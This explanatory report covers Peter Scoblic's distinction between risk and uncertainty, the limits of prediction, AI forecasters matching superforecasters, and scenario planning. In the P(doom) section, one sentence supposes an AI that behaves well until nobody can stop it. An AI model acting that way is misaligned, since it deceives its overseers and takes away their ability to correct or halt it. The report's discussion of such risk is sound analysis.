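# Peter Scoblic on uncertainty, risk and imagination in strategy

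## How Scoblic distinguishes uncertainty from risk

J. Peter Scoblic is an American writer on national security and a scholar of strategic foresight, the disciplined use of several imagined futures to guide present choices. He edited *Arms Control Today* early in his career and was later executive editor of *The New Republic* and of *Foreign Policy*. He was also deputy staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, where he worked on the approval of the New START arms treaty with Russia and wrote foreign policy speeches for the committee's chairman, John Kerry. In 2020 he earned a doctorate at Harvard Business School, and that year he co-founded Event Horizon Strategies, a foresight consultancy. He has held two fellowships at New America, a think tank. According to NTI's *Peter Scoblic*, his latest fellowship was at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, where he worked on how AI could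 affect decisions in a nuclear crisis. It ended in March 2026. He is now writing a history of the attempt to quantify decision-making.

Scoblic studies how anyone can make strategy when the future is uncertain, a question he came to through forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that some people could put good probabilities on political events. Scoblic told the blog Mechanical Dolphin in 2020 that this struck him as magic and led him back to graduate school. There he came to see Tetlock's research as "transmuting uncertainty into risk", and he grew interested in the uncertainty that remained. The economist Frank Knight gave "risk" and "uncertainty" their technical meanings.

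### Knight's three kinds of probability

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight wanted to explain why firms make profits at all. In a perfectly competitive market, rivals who could foresee a product's selling price would bid up the cost of labor and materials until nothing remained between cost and price. Bad luck does not change this so long as everyone knows the odds. Knight borrows the example of champagne makers, who lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting. They can't say which bottles will go, but they treat the loss as one more cost and pass it on to the customer. Profit must therefore come from some other kind of ignorance. To find it, Knight divided probability judgments into three types, according to how well one can group the case at hand with others like it:

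- **A priori probability.** A perfect die has six faces and nothing that favors any of them, so the chance of a six is 1/6. Throwing the die a few hundred thousand times to check would be ridiculous, in Knight's view.
- **Statistical probability.** Nobody can work out from first principles the chance that a building will burn. An insurer has to count fires among similar buildings, and the resulting figure describes the group. Knight doubted that anyone would confidently call it the "real" chance for one particular building.
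- **Estimates.** A manufacturer is thinking of enlarging his factory. He works through what figures he has and ends with a judgment about how the expansion will turn out, and he probably has a view of how far to trust that judgment. But the decision is too unlike other decisions for a table of past cases to show how likely he is to be wrong.

Knight then reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Firms can turn risks into costs by pooling them or insuring against them. They cannot do this with uncertainty like the factory owner's, and Knight traced the entrepreneur's income to it. Scoblic makes the same point in Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), where he says that because the future is uncertain, people form different ideas of it and make competing choices, from which some of them profit.

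### Uncertainty as the lack of an analogous case

Scoblic defines uncertainty more specifically than a common summary of Knight, in which we know the odds under risk but not under uncertainty. The first essay of his dissertation, *Learning from the Future* (2020), makes the absence of an analogous circumstance the defining characteristic of uncertainty. That summer, he wrote more simply in *Harvard Business Review* that uncertainty stems from "our inability to compare the present to anything we've previously experienced" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2020).

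Knight's text supports this reading well. He wrote that "all reasoning rests on the principle of analogy," since we judge the future by assuming that past connections will hold again. Foss (2024), in *How is Strategic Management Useful in a World of Knightian Uncertainty?*, likewise treats classification as the basis of probability estimates; people who cannot classify a situation form an "image" of the future and act on that. So Scoblic perhaps shifts Knight's emphasis more than he departs from him, by stressing the lack of comparable cases over the lack of a numerical probability.

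The change still matters because "the odds are unknown" can describe someone who hasn't bothered to look them up. A homeowner who has never seen an insurer's tables does not know the odds of a fire, but the fire is a risk because someone else has counted past fires. More research cannot fix a lack of analogues, because nothing comparable has happened so far. The definition also suggests a remedy, since people who lack real cases might invent some, as the strategist Herman Kahn did for nuclear war.

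It also makes the difference between risk and uncertainty one of degree, because situations can be more or less alike. Knight recognized that no insurer ever assembles a perfectly uniform class of buildings, and that probably no decision is so strange that it can't be compared with anything. He concluded that estimates differ from statistical probabilities as "a matter of degree only." In a 2021 slide deck, *Managing Geopolitical Risks Through Strategic Foresight*, Scoblic follows a quotation from Knight with the heading "From Dichotomy to Continuum." On the closing slide, he credits forecasts with moving us "from uncertainty toward risk", which implies that the two lie on a scale.

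### The argument built on the definition

Scoblic's case for imagination in strategy rests on this definition. As premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. Strategic choices often turn on situations that have no close analogues.
2. Without close analogues, nobody can calculate the odds.
3. Planning only on calculated odds leaves an organization exposed to what it never imagined.
4. Strategists therefore also need methods that widen the range of futures they consider.

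Knight would have thought the "often" in the opening premise too weak, since he held that most conduct, in business and outside it, involves unique situations. *How is strategy useful in a world of knightian uncertainty* (2024), a paper that thanks Scoblic for discussion, applies the label "Knightian uncertainty" to only a subset of strategic decisions. Its running example is Thomas Edison's launch of the first electric lighting system. This narrower use seems closer to the truth, since a firm replacing its delivery vans has plenty of earlier vans to go by. Scoblic supports the premise with striking examples (nuclear strategy, the pandemic and climate change), which can't establish how often such uncertainty occurs. But the argument only requires that some of the choices with the largest stakes involve it, as Edison's plainly did.

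Climate change involves both risk and uncertainty. In KPMG's interview *Getting better at seeing ahead*, Scoblic said that scientists can give probabilities for many of the physical effects of warming, such as sea-level rise. The effects on societies, economies and politics are uncertain because "we lack analogies to past experience." He added a third condition, ignorance, for effects that no one has yet thought of.

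This example suggests that the premise about calculation is slightly too broad, though. Nobody has watched an industrial civilization warm its planet before, so the physical changes, taken as a whole, also have no close analogue. Scientists can still model them because the parts, such as ice melting and water expanding as it warms, are familiar from countless earlier cases. The premise should therefore be that nobody can calculate the odds when neither the event nor its parts have close analogues. Knight left room for this, since he thought practical reasoning depends on things being alike in some respects and different in others.

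### Four cases, from dice to extinction

Throws of a die are at one end of the scale. They are alike in every respect that matters, so the analogy between them is virtually perfect and calculating the odds requires no records of past throws. Such a priori probability is little help to strategists because, in Knight's words, it is "practically never met with in business."

In fire insurance, actuaries keep dividing buildings into finer groups to compare like with like. They could never finish, and Knight noticed that they would not want to. If two buildings were identical in every respect, including their circumstances, both would burn or neither would, and there would be no probability involved. Insurance works because the buildings are similar enough to group together, while the causes that determine which ones burn are distributed more or less at random.

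A new pandemic is another case, and the one that made Scoblic's 2020 article timely. As Wladawsky-Berger summarizes it, a life insurer can work from records of age, health and smoking, whereas in 2020 people did not even know how best to frame their questions about Covid-19. Yet Scoblic would not call the pandemic a surprise. In Harvard Business Review's *Future-Proofing Your Strategy with Scenario Planning* (2020), he pointed to the pandemics of the previous decade, years of government exercises, and the playbook that the Obama administration had left its successor. No one had anticipated its precise form. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King made the same distinction in Prospect, writing that a pandemic was likely at some point but that people could only guess at its shape. Whether a pandemic will occur is therefore a question fairly close to the insurer's, while how a particular one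 will affect offices, schools and supply chains is much more uncertain.

Human extinction caused by AI is about as far toward uncertainty as a question can get. (This report applies Scoblic's test here as an illustration, and the conclusions are not his.) People who worry about it trade estimates of "P(doom)", the probability of doom. Harford (2026) recounts in *The problem with P(doom)* that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate." The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that Tetlock has joined, uses AI systems to make the forecasts. Their estimate of the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people is under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

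These figures conflict more sharply than they first appear to. If AI kills everyone within a decade, it will also have killed a billion people before 2050, so anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure must also put the chance of the lesser disaster above 10%, at least double the AI forecasters' number. We have no record of earlier cases to show whose estimate is closer, and if AI did kill everyone, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts with the outcome.

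To get around this, the Outlook also forecasts smaller losses, down to a thousand lives, which people can observe and which might carry information about larger ones. In Scoblic's terms, the project is looking for analogues. Small AI disasters would be useful analogues if huge ones would grow from the same causes. If extinction would instead require a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it, a record of minor accidents would be a poor guide.

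### The objection from betting

Many economists would say that the dispute over P(doom) is an ordinary disagreement about a probability and that Knight's category of uncertainty is empty. The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in "Truth and Probability" (1926) that you can measure how strongly a person believes something by the bets they would accept. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if some event happens, and *p* is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell it. Let *q* be your price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event does not happen. Exactly one of the tickets will pay. If *p* + *q* is more than 1, a bookmaker can sell you both and keep *p* + *q* − 1 whatever happens. If the sum is less than 1, the bookmaker can buy both from you and again be sure of a profit. You avoid a certain loss only if *p* + *q* = 1, and similar arguments yield the other laws of probability.

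This reasoning applies even to an event that resembles no other. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey certain rules of consistency acts as if guided by a single set of probabilities. Milton Friedman concluded in his textbook *Price Theory* that Knight's distinction is not valid, because we can treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a numerical probability. A government that declines to pay for a precaution has acted as if the danger were small enough to ignore, even if no official wrote down a figure. This view largely prevailed among economists. Bhide notes in *Uncertainty and Enterprise* that Knight's claims about uncertainty and profit never entered formal economics.

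The reply is that people can always produce a number, but it may rest on nothing. Knight had made most of this argument decades before Savage wrote. He imagines an urn of red and black balls. A man who knows only that both colors are present would have to bet as if the chances were even. A man who knows that there are three red balls to each black one would put red at 75%. Both have a number, but only the second man's comes from a count. Knight says an estimate has the same *form* as a probability because both are fractions, but he thought it "fatally misleading" to treat the estimate as an objective chance.

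The difference also affects what people do. Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961 that many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on an urn with 100 balls in an unknown mixture, whichever color wins. No single set of probabilities fits these choices, because red and black in the unknown urn would each need a probability below one half. A follower of Savage can call the preference a mistake, and perhaps it is, but people who have it are responding to a real lack of information about the second urn.

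Scoblic's position is milder than Knight's. He allows "subjective estimates" where analogies fail. In *Mechanical Dolphin* he asks whether a 72% probability has meaning or is "merely a simulacrum of meaning", but he attributes this worry to scenario planners and also warns that people can find stories seductive, just as they do numbers. Recht (2026), in *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, more bluntly criticizes the error bars that economists put around growth forecasts, arguing that the probabilities depend on a chain of modeling decisions no one can verify, and that no second set of error bars shows the uncertainty in the modeling.

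The betting argument defeats any definition of uncertainty as the absence of a number. It is much weaker against Scoblic's definition, which concerns the basis for the number, and this is probably the best reason to prefer his. But Knight noticed that we can group cases by the person judging as well as by the thing judged, by asking how often that person has been right before "in all sorts of situations." Forecasting tournaments do this. A probability for a one-off event may therefore have a basis if it comes from someone with a good record on similar questions. The difficulty remains for P(doom), because a record on elections and exchange rates may not carry over to human extinction.

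### The trouble with loose resemblance

A second objection concerns the word "analogous." Any event resembles some class of past events if described generally enough, so a situation without analogues might never occur. Knight himself conceded that it is always possible to form classes "if the bars are let down", and that one could even tabulate factory expansions and see what share succeeded. But he found it hard to imagine a manufacturer acting on that figure.

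Treating uncertainty as a matter of degree resolves the logical point, but in practice someone still has to decide which similarities between events matter. Suppose an analyst at the end of 2019 had wanted the odds of a pandemic in the following decade. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and four in about a century gives a chance of roughly one in three per decade. Counting only pandemics as deadly as that of 1918 leaves one case and a chance of about 9%. Counting only pandemics caused by a coronavirus leaves no cases. All three classes are defensible, and the analyst can't tell from the historical record which one to use.

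This suggests that we can roughly place a case on Scoblic's continuum by trying several reasonable reference classes and seeing how much the answers vary. For a house fire, grouping houses by street or by building material instead would usually change the estimate modestly, and next year's claims will show which grouping did better. For the pandemic, the answers range from zero to a third. For extinction by AI, someone who classes AI as a new technology finds that no new technology has ever wiped out humanity, while someone who classes it as a more capable competitor can point to many species that did not survive one. Those estimates cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1. However, neither this method nor Scoblic's continuum gives the strategist a fixed point at which to stop calculating.

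## Why Scoblic thinks prediction is not enough

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who joined American intelligence in 1941, believed that careful analysts could predict far more than most people supposed. From 1952 to 1967 he directed the CIA's Office of National Estimates, where his job was to anticipate what other countries would do. In *Beacon and Warning*, Scoblic (2018) admires Kent's methods but calls his hope for a science of prediction hubris. Scoblic saw the same hubris in the excitement about AI forecasting at the time.

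### Kent's science of estimates

Kent wrote in 1949 that analysts with enough information should be able to make shrewd guesses about what any country would do "in any circumstance whatsoever." His confidence came from the social scientists of his day, who were starting to treat societies like physical systems with laws that research could uncover. The historian Hunter Heyck studied the flagship journals of the five largest American social sciences and found that authors said they were "modeling" something in none of the articles from before 1940, but in half of them by the 1970s.

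Much of Kent's practice has held up. He once asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they read "serious possibility," and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. After that he wanted analysts to state odds. When a colleague complained that this would make the CIA sound like a betting shop, Kent said he would "rather be a bookie than a goddamn poet." He also warned analysts against favoring evidence that fit what they already believed, which psychologists now call confirmation bias. His remedy was to consider many explanations of the same facts, which Scoblic sees as the basis of scenario planning.

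In September 1962 Kent's office concluded that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear missiles in Cuba, when Soviet missiles were already arriving there. Kent later explained that the Soviet leaders had acted against their own past behavior and against their understanding of how seriously Washington would take the move. His analysts had relied on precedent to predict an adversary who was doing something new. This fits Scoblic's account of uncertainty as a lack of analogous cases, but it doesn't show that nobody could have put sensible odds on the missiles. An analyst who gave them a 15% chance would have wrongly thought the missiles unlikely, but would still have given the president a good reason to keep looking.

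The office had successes too, such as anticipating the launch of Sputnik, but no one could work out its overall record. Some of the facts remained unclear, and each estimate contained many judgments. Analysts also tended to express their confidence in words rather than the odds Kent preferred, so readers often couldn't tell afterwards whether a judgment had been right. Abbot Smith, Kent's successor, thought a full statistical audit was impossible and compared the estimates to the Bible, which people can quote in support of almost anything. The Nixon administration abolished the office in 1973, partly because Henry Kissinger found its papers opaque.

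The missing audit also weakens Scoblic's own case. He writes that the office was often wrong, but a list of famous misses can't show how often, and Kent's science of prediction was never actually tested.

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, a *Foreign Affairs* article written with Philip Tetlock, Scoblic (2020) recounts how analysts at the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's think tank, went wrong despite having plenty of numbers. They tried to plan a nuclear war with statistical methods that had worked for individual battles. Their first model led them to recommend a fleet of aging turboprop bombers that carried no bombs, because the United States lacked the fissile material to arm them. The planes would overwhelm Soviet air defenses, and the analysts had given no weight to the pilots' lives. Adding the pilots to the model would be easy, but analysts can't list everything they have left out. RAND's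 analysts noticed this omission because the answer was absurd, and they might well have accepted a more reasonable-looking answer that rested on an equally bad omission.

### Why human affairs resist prediction

Scoblic's most general reason is that we have too little theory and data about human systems. Astronomers can predict where a planet will be because they know the laws of its motion. Netflix has no comparable laws of taste, but it has enough records of what people watched to guess what they will watch next. In international politics, scholars dispute the laws and often have few relevant cases. Even economists rarely predict recessions, and nearly all of them missed the 2008 financial crisis.

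This is a claim about what people know now, so better theories and more data could weaken it. Scoblic goes further and says that some uncertainty is irreducible, and that people would lack agency without it. The second part doesn't follow, because a friend can correctly predict that you will refuse a bribe without taking the choice away from you.

Estimates can also change what they estimate. In Scoblic's example, a hawkish assessment of Soviet policy leads to a tougher American policy, and the Soviet Union responds by spending more on its military. A warning can prevent the disaster it describes. In 1954 Herbert Simon and, independently, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that an accurate forecast is sometimes still possible. Suppose the government takes more precautions the higher the published probability *p* of an attack, so that the true chance becomes 0.6 − 0.5*p*. If the CIA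 publishes 60%, the true chance drops to 30% and the forecast is wrong. If it publishes 40%, the true chance is also 40%, and a forecaster who understands how the government reacts can find that number.

The trick depends on the government reacting gradually, though. Suppose the government ignores any forecast below 50% and mobilizes at 50% or more, which cuts the chance of attack from 60% to 10%. Every forecast is then wrong, because one below 50% leaves the true chance at 60% and one of 50% or more reduces it to 10%. Decisions to mobilize or sign a treaty are often all-or-nothing, so Scoblic's point is strongest for the estimates that policymakers take most seriously. The CIA could state the odds assuming that policy stays the same, but no one could check them once policy had changed.

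### How well people forecast

Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* is the usual evidence that experts forecast badly. When the experts in his study were completely certain that something would happen, it happened only 80% of the time. *A Better Crystal Ball* repeats the study's most famous line, that experts had trouble beating "dart-tossing chimpanzees." Tetlock has since corrected this impression in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, written with Karvetski and other colleagues. They say the 2005 study never showed that experts were no better than chimps. It did show that experts struggled to beat educated outsiders and, on some subjects, a simple extrapolation from past frequencies.

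Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Forecasters score better when they admit their doubts. An expert who always claims certainty and is right 80% of the time averages 0.20, but would have averaged 0.16 by saying 80% each time. An older version of the score adds the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure and makes the scale run from 0 to 2.

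From 2011 to 2015, American intelligence agencies sponsored a forecasting tournament in which, according to Scoblic, 2,400 volunteers made 400,000 forecasts on 500 geopolitical questions. The top 2% had an average score of 0.25 in the first year, which he calls significantly better than chance. That is true only on the older 0-to-2 scale, where always saying 50% scores 0.5. Tetlock's best forecasters reportedly also did 30% better than CIA analysts who could read classified information. The exact figure deserves some caution, because Scoblic's source in 2018 for their lead over the CIA was a newspaper column. Still, the tournament showed that people can put useful odds on political events that Knight might have thought unmeasurable.

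### How fast accuracy fades

Scoblic and Tetlock wrote in 2020 that even the best forecasters become hard to distinguish from random guessers by three to five years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues later pointed out that the 2005 study had no data on whether forecasting was futile beyond that range. But Tetlock had asked 13 people some longer-range questions in 1988 and 34 people in 1997, and the last of their 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

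Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. The researchers picked subjects that change slowly, but not so slowly that "no change" would always be right. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear cases and 23% of the border cases changed.

Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than the other forecasters, averaging 0.034 on the 0-to-1 scale against 0.057. Their 25-year forecasts scored about 0.05, whereas always predicting "no change" would have scored about 0.12. In 1997, one forecaster thought that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage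 over other forecasters (0.097 against 0.092), and errors about borders grew 2.5 times as fast with time.

The researchers admit to "loading the methodological dice" by choosing questions that gave forecasters a chance. The samples were also tiny, and participants spent about a minute on each country. But a few good 25-year forecasts are enough to show that three to five years is not a general limit on forecasting. Accuracy fades at different rates in different subjects, and seems to fade more slowly where specialists have durable knowledge, such as what a country needs to build a bomb.

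The study also contains a result that favors Scoblic, because the proliferation specialists' lead on nuclear war depended on no such war happening. In 1997 they put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while the others said 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in that decade, they would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 on the nuclear-war questions against 0.73 for the others.

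### Questions that forecasters can't answer

Forecasters can be scored only on questions that pass the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer them without asking what they mean. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" fails, as do many of the questions policymakers care about most. Forecasters can give the odds that a clash with the Chinese navy will kill at least two Americans by the end of the year, but not the odds that China will threaten American interests over the coming decades, because nobody can define precisely what would count as a threat or an interest. Scoblic proposes replacing that question with several precise ones, but someone would then have to judge which of them bear on the vague one.

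A precise forecast also gives little information about how much an event matters. In 2020 Scoblic and Tetlock contrasted the question of whether Vladimir Putin would give up power within two years with that of what his departure would mean for relations between Russia and the United States. If forecasters put the chance of his leaving at 10%, the right response would still depend on what was likely to follow. Washington might draft an offer if he would probably hand over to a friendlier government, but it should prepare for an emergency if his departure would set off a struggle for control of the nuclear arsenal. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, makes a similar complaint in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), arguing that decision makers also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so.

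### What Scoblic has said about AI

In *Beacon and Warning*, Scoblic described AI as primarily a predictive technology, since many of its tasks involve anticipating what a person would do. Three scholars at the University of Toronto had argued that machines would become a cheaper and better substitute for human prediction, as they had for arithmetic. Scoblic objected that some uncertainty is irreducible, so a country has to imagine several futures, and he thought that "imagination is the purview of humans." By handing more and more of its thinking to machines, the United States might therefore weaken its imagination and, as a result, its ability to predict.

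Scoblic expected AI to have a central role in forecasting. He mentioned the hope that people and machines would do better together, and wanted researchers to test this. In the 2020 article, he and Tetlock credited AI with helping analysts combine models and large amounts of data, as weather forecasters do.

### AI forecasters reach the human level

Researchers have run many such tests. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, Tetlock's name for the people with the best records. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, which scored 0.101 on the 0-to-1 scale. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 and projected that AI systems would match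 them in November 2026.

It came sooner. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from forecasting platforms, which often concern one-off events. Cassi's software breaks a question into smaller ones and searches for recent information. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyzes their reasoning.

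In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated them. The firm also suspected that the AI systems were copying market prices, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest that largely meets the first objection and makes copying harder. Ten professional forecasters and the best bots answer the same new questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question on Metaculus's scoring system. In spring 2026, Metaculus found them 1.25 points behind over 99 questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts the latest gap at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from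 luck. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions in which people and bots also compete. On August 20 a bot was leading the summer Cup, and, according to de Neufville, AI held five of the top ten places.

AI has done better still at a business task. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked language models to compare pairs of projects from a set of 30 technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and predict which in each pair would raise more. They turned the answers into rankings. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the ranking by final totals, where 1 would be a perfect match. The human judges, 346 managers and three trained investors, scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Teams of people and AI did no better than the best model alone,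 which, at least on this task, is evidence against the hope for hybrids that Scoblic mentioned.

### Which of Scoblic's claims survive

These results overturn Scoblic's reply to the Toronto scholars. A machine can replace human forecasters without eliminating uncertainty if it forecasts as well as they do for less money, and AI now does so on short-term questions. For such questions, the enthusiasm he called overzealous in 2018 was mostly justified.

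The tie between AI and the best human forecasters doesn't affect Scoblic's claim about irreducible uncertainty, because it doesn't show how much either could still improve. The spring figures imply a score of roughly 0.085 for the superforecasters, about what someone would get by always giving a 71% probability to whatever then happened. That leaves a good deal of doubt. Better systems may remove some of it, but how much will only become clear as they improve.

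The claim that imagination belongs to humans looks much weaker than it did in 2018. Metaculus instructs its own bots to describe one scenario in which the answer is yes and another in which it is no before they give a probability. AI can therefore routinely produce imagined futures, although forecasting scores don't measure whether those futures are original or would help a strategist. It is also hard to still call AI primarily a predictive technology. People use language models for much besides forecasting, including solving open problems in mathematics, even though the models generate text by predicting the next word.

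Forecasting contests can't show whether people lose their imagination by delegating to AI, but Csaszar and colleagues cite two more relevant experiments. In one, language models changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic problem without necessarily making their predictions more accurate. In the other, the design of the AI tool determined whether people evaluated its answers critically or accepted them passively. Scoblic's worry is therefore reasonable, but the harm probably depends on how people use the tools.

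The contests also provide little evidence about how well people or models can answer questions without precedent. Contest questions must be settled within months and have indisputable answers, and such questions tend to have many analogues. Entrants in the spring Metaculus contest had to predict how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and Good Judgment complained that ForecastBench's supposedly harder questions included whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. The 30 Kickstarter projects that Csaszar and colleagues used also had many predecessors on the site. By Scoblic's definition, they were closer to risk than to Knight's irreducible uncertainty, which Csaszar and colleagues say strategic decisions involve.

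The progress of AI itself may be a better test. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it solved one within months. One surprise proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and some of the experts Alexander mentions don't see a problem with the forecasts. But repeated errors in the same direction are what Scoblic would expect when forecasters extrapolate from a past that no longer resembles the present. The AI forecasters also made these errors, so they may have acquired some human blind spots in reaching the human level.

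## Imagined futures as a substitute for experience

Herman Kahn, a physicist and mathematician at RAND, thought that strategists with no past cases to learn from should invent some. Nuclear war was "so far from our experience," he wrote, that people could hardly reason about it from history. He wrote scenarios, stories of how such a war might begin and unfold, to give planners what he called "ersatz experience." Scoblic's definition of uncertainty suggests the same remedy. Scoblic told Mechanical Dolphin that scenarios are "fake analogies," which give people something to compare a new event with.

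Strategists still lack experience of nuclear war. In *The Uncertainty of the Unthinkable*, Scoblic (2023) repeats three figures from the scholar Francis Gavin: two atomic bombs have been used in war, nine states now have nuclear weapons, and there have been no nuclear wars. Nobody can prove how much the absence of nuclear war is due to deterrence and how much to luck.

But invented cases, unlike real ones, can't be used to calculate odds. An insurer couldn't work out the odds of a fire by writing ten stories in which a house burns down, and a planner who has read Kahn's scenarios still can't calculate the odds of nuclear war. The planner may have noticed a possibility, though, or found that there is no plan for it. Kahn claimed little more than this for war games, another of his "strange aids to thought." He thought a game was useful if a player came away saying that a particular response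 had never occurred to him.

RAND's experience in the 1950s is a reason not to expect too much of simulated experience. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes how RAND's mathematicians and social scientists each built simulations of the Cold War. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. The article argues that this was mainly because the social scientists' game was realistic enough to engage the players' emotions. Someone who had played only one of the games would have learned a lesson that the other contradicted, and there was no real nuclear war to check either lesson against.

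### Failures of imagination

In his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history of Pearl Harbor, the economist Thomas Schelling warned of "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable." American commanders expected Japan to strike somewhere, but the army in Hawaii worried most about sabotage and parked its planes close together to guard them, which made them easy targets from the air. Scoblic also quotes Schelling's later remark that nobody can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him." The 9/11 Commission called for "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination" in government, and Scoblic has taken up this aim.

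The planners may not have lacked imagination, however. American carriers had staged a mock dawn raid on Pearl Harbor in a 1932 exercise, and Scoblic himself points out that officials had rehearsed pandemics for years before Covid-19. In both cases somebody had imagined roughly the right thing, but the government hadn't considered it likely enough to prepare for properly. More imagination would have given officials a longer list of dangers without helping them decide which ones to spend money on.

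### How scenario planning works

Pierre Wack, an executive at Royal Dutch Shell, came across scenarios in the 1970s at the Hudson Institute, which Kahn had co-founded. He used them to challenge his colleagues' assumption that Shell would keep its access to Middle Eastern oil. As businesses took up the method it became more structured, and its best-known form is a two-by-two grid. Suppose a ferry company has to replace its fleet and wants to plan for 2045:

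1. **Choose two uncertainties** that matter a great deal to the decision and that nobody can settle now. The company picks the number of tourists and whether diesel or electricity will be the cheaper way to run a ship.
2. **Cross their extremes.** Many or few tourists, combined with cheap diesel or cheap electricity, make four possible worlds.
3. **Work backward from each world**, asking how it came about. Few tourists and cheap electricity might follow from years of wildfire smoke and a government program to build charging docks. In telling this story, the planners notice that commuters would become their main customers, and that commuters want frequent sailings more than large ships.
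4. **Test each plan against all four worlds.** The company compares one large diesel ferry with two small ferries that can later take batteries. The table gives invented profits in millions of dollars.

| World in 2045 | One large ferry | Two small ferries |
|---|---|---|
| Many tourists, cheap diesel | 12 | 5 |
| Many tourists, cheap electricity | 6 | 5 |
| Few tourists, cheap diesel | −4 | 2 |
| Few tourists, cheap electricity | −8 | 2 |

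A scenario planner would call the small ferries the robust choice because they make money in every scenario. Whether they are the best choice depends on the odds. If cheap diesel and cheap electricity are equally likely, the large ferry has the higher expected profit whenever the chance of many tourists is above two-thirds. At 90%, its expected profit is $7.5 million, against $4.7 million for the small ferries. The company might still reject the large ferry if an $8 million loss would mean bankruptcy. Otherwise, if it chooses the small ferries, it is acting as if a slump is reasonably likely, whether or not anyone has said so.

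Scoblic ran an exercise of this kind in 2023, about the nuclear dangers that the United States might face in 2043. He surveyed 100 nuclear experts, received 50 replies and brought 20 of the respondents together online for a day. The two uncertainties were political polarization in the United States and international cooperation on climate change. Each of four teams described one of the resulting worlds, and Scoblic later expanded their outlines into stories. In one story, a fake video of Indian soldiers desecrating Pakistani corpses helps push the two countries to the brink of nuclear war.

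The participants gave the day a median score of 4 out of 5 for usefulness, but few said it had changed their opinions about future nuclear dangers. One of them did write, though, "We considered ideas I had never brought to mind." The participants also struggled to think of any plausible way for American politics to become less polarized. Perhaps there isn't one, but people also judge what is plausible by what they have seen before. A planner who rejects every future that seems implausible is therefore choosing among futures based on the same experience that scenarios were meant to supplement.

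### Holding several futures in mind

Managers faced with something new tend to compare it with their own past. In the second essay of his dissertation, Scoblic argues that this can fix their attention too early on a "focal hypothesis", the explanation or outcome they treat as most likely. They then fall into the confirmation bias that Kent warned against and forget to ask whether the same evidence would fit something else. Considering several imagined futures should make this mistake less common and improve their judgment.

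Scoblic's example is the Korean airliner that the Soviet Union shot down in 1983. Many Americans took this as proof that the Soviets had knowingly killed civilians. Suppose an analyst had thought the Soviets equally likely to shoot down an airliner knowingly or by mistaking it for a spy plane. News of the shootdown fits both explanations, so the analyst should still think them equally likely. An analyst who had considered only deliberate murder would feel that the news confirmed it. Scoblic thinks rivals who build scenarios about each other are less likely to make such errors, though he calls this "a testable hypothesis, not a sacred belief."

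Tests so far partly support it. In *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) cite research led by one of their group, Shardul Phadnis, which found that scenario planning helps leaders develop more flexible strategies. But a more flexible strategy can earn less, as the ferry company's small ships do if the tourists come.

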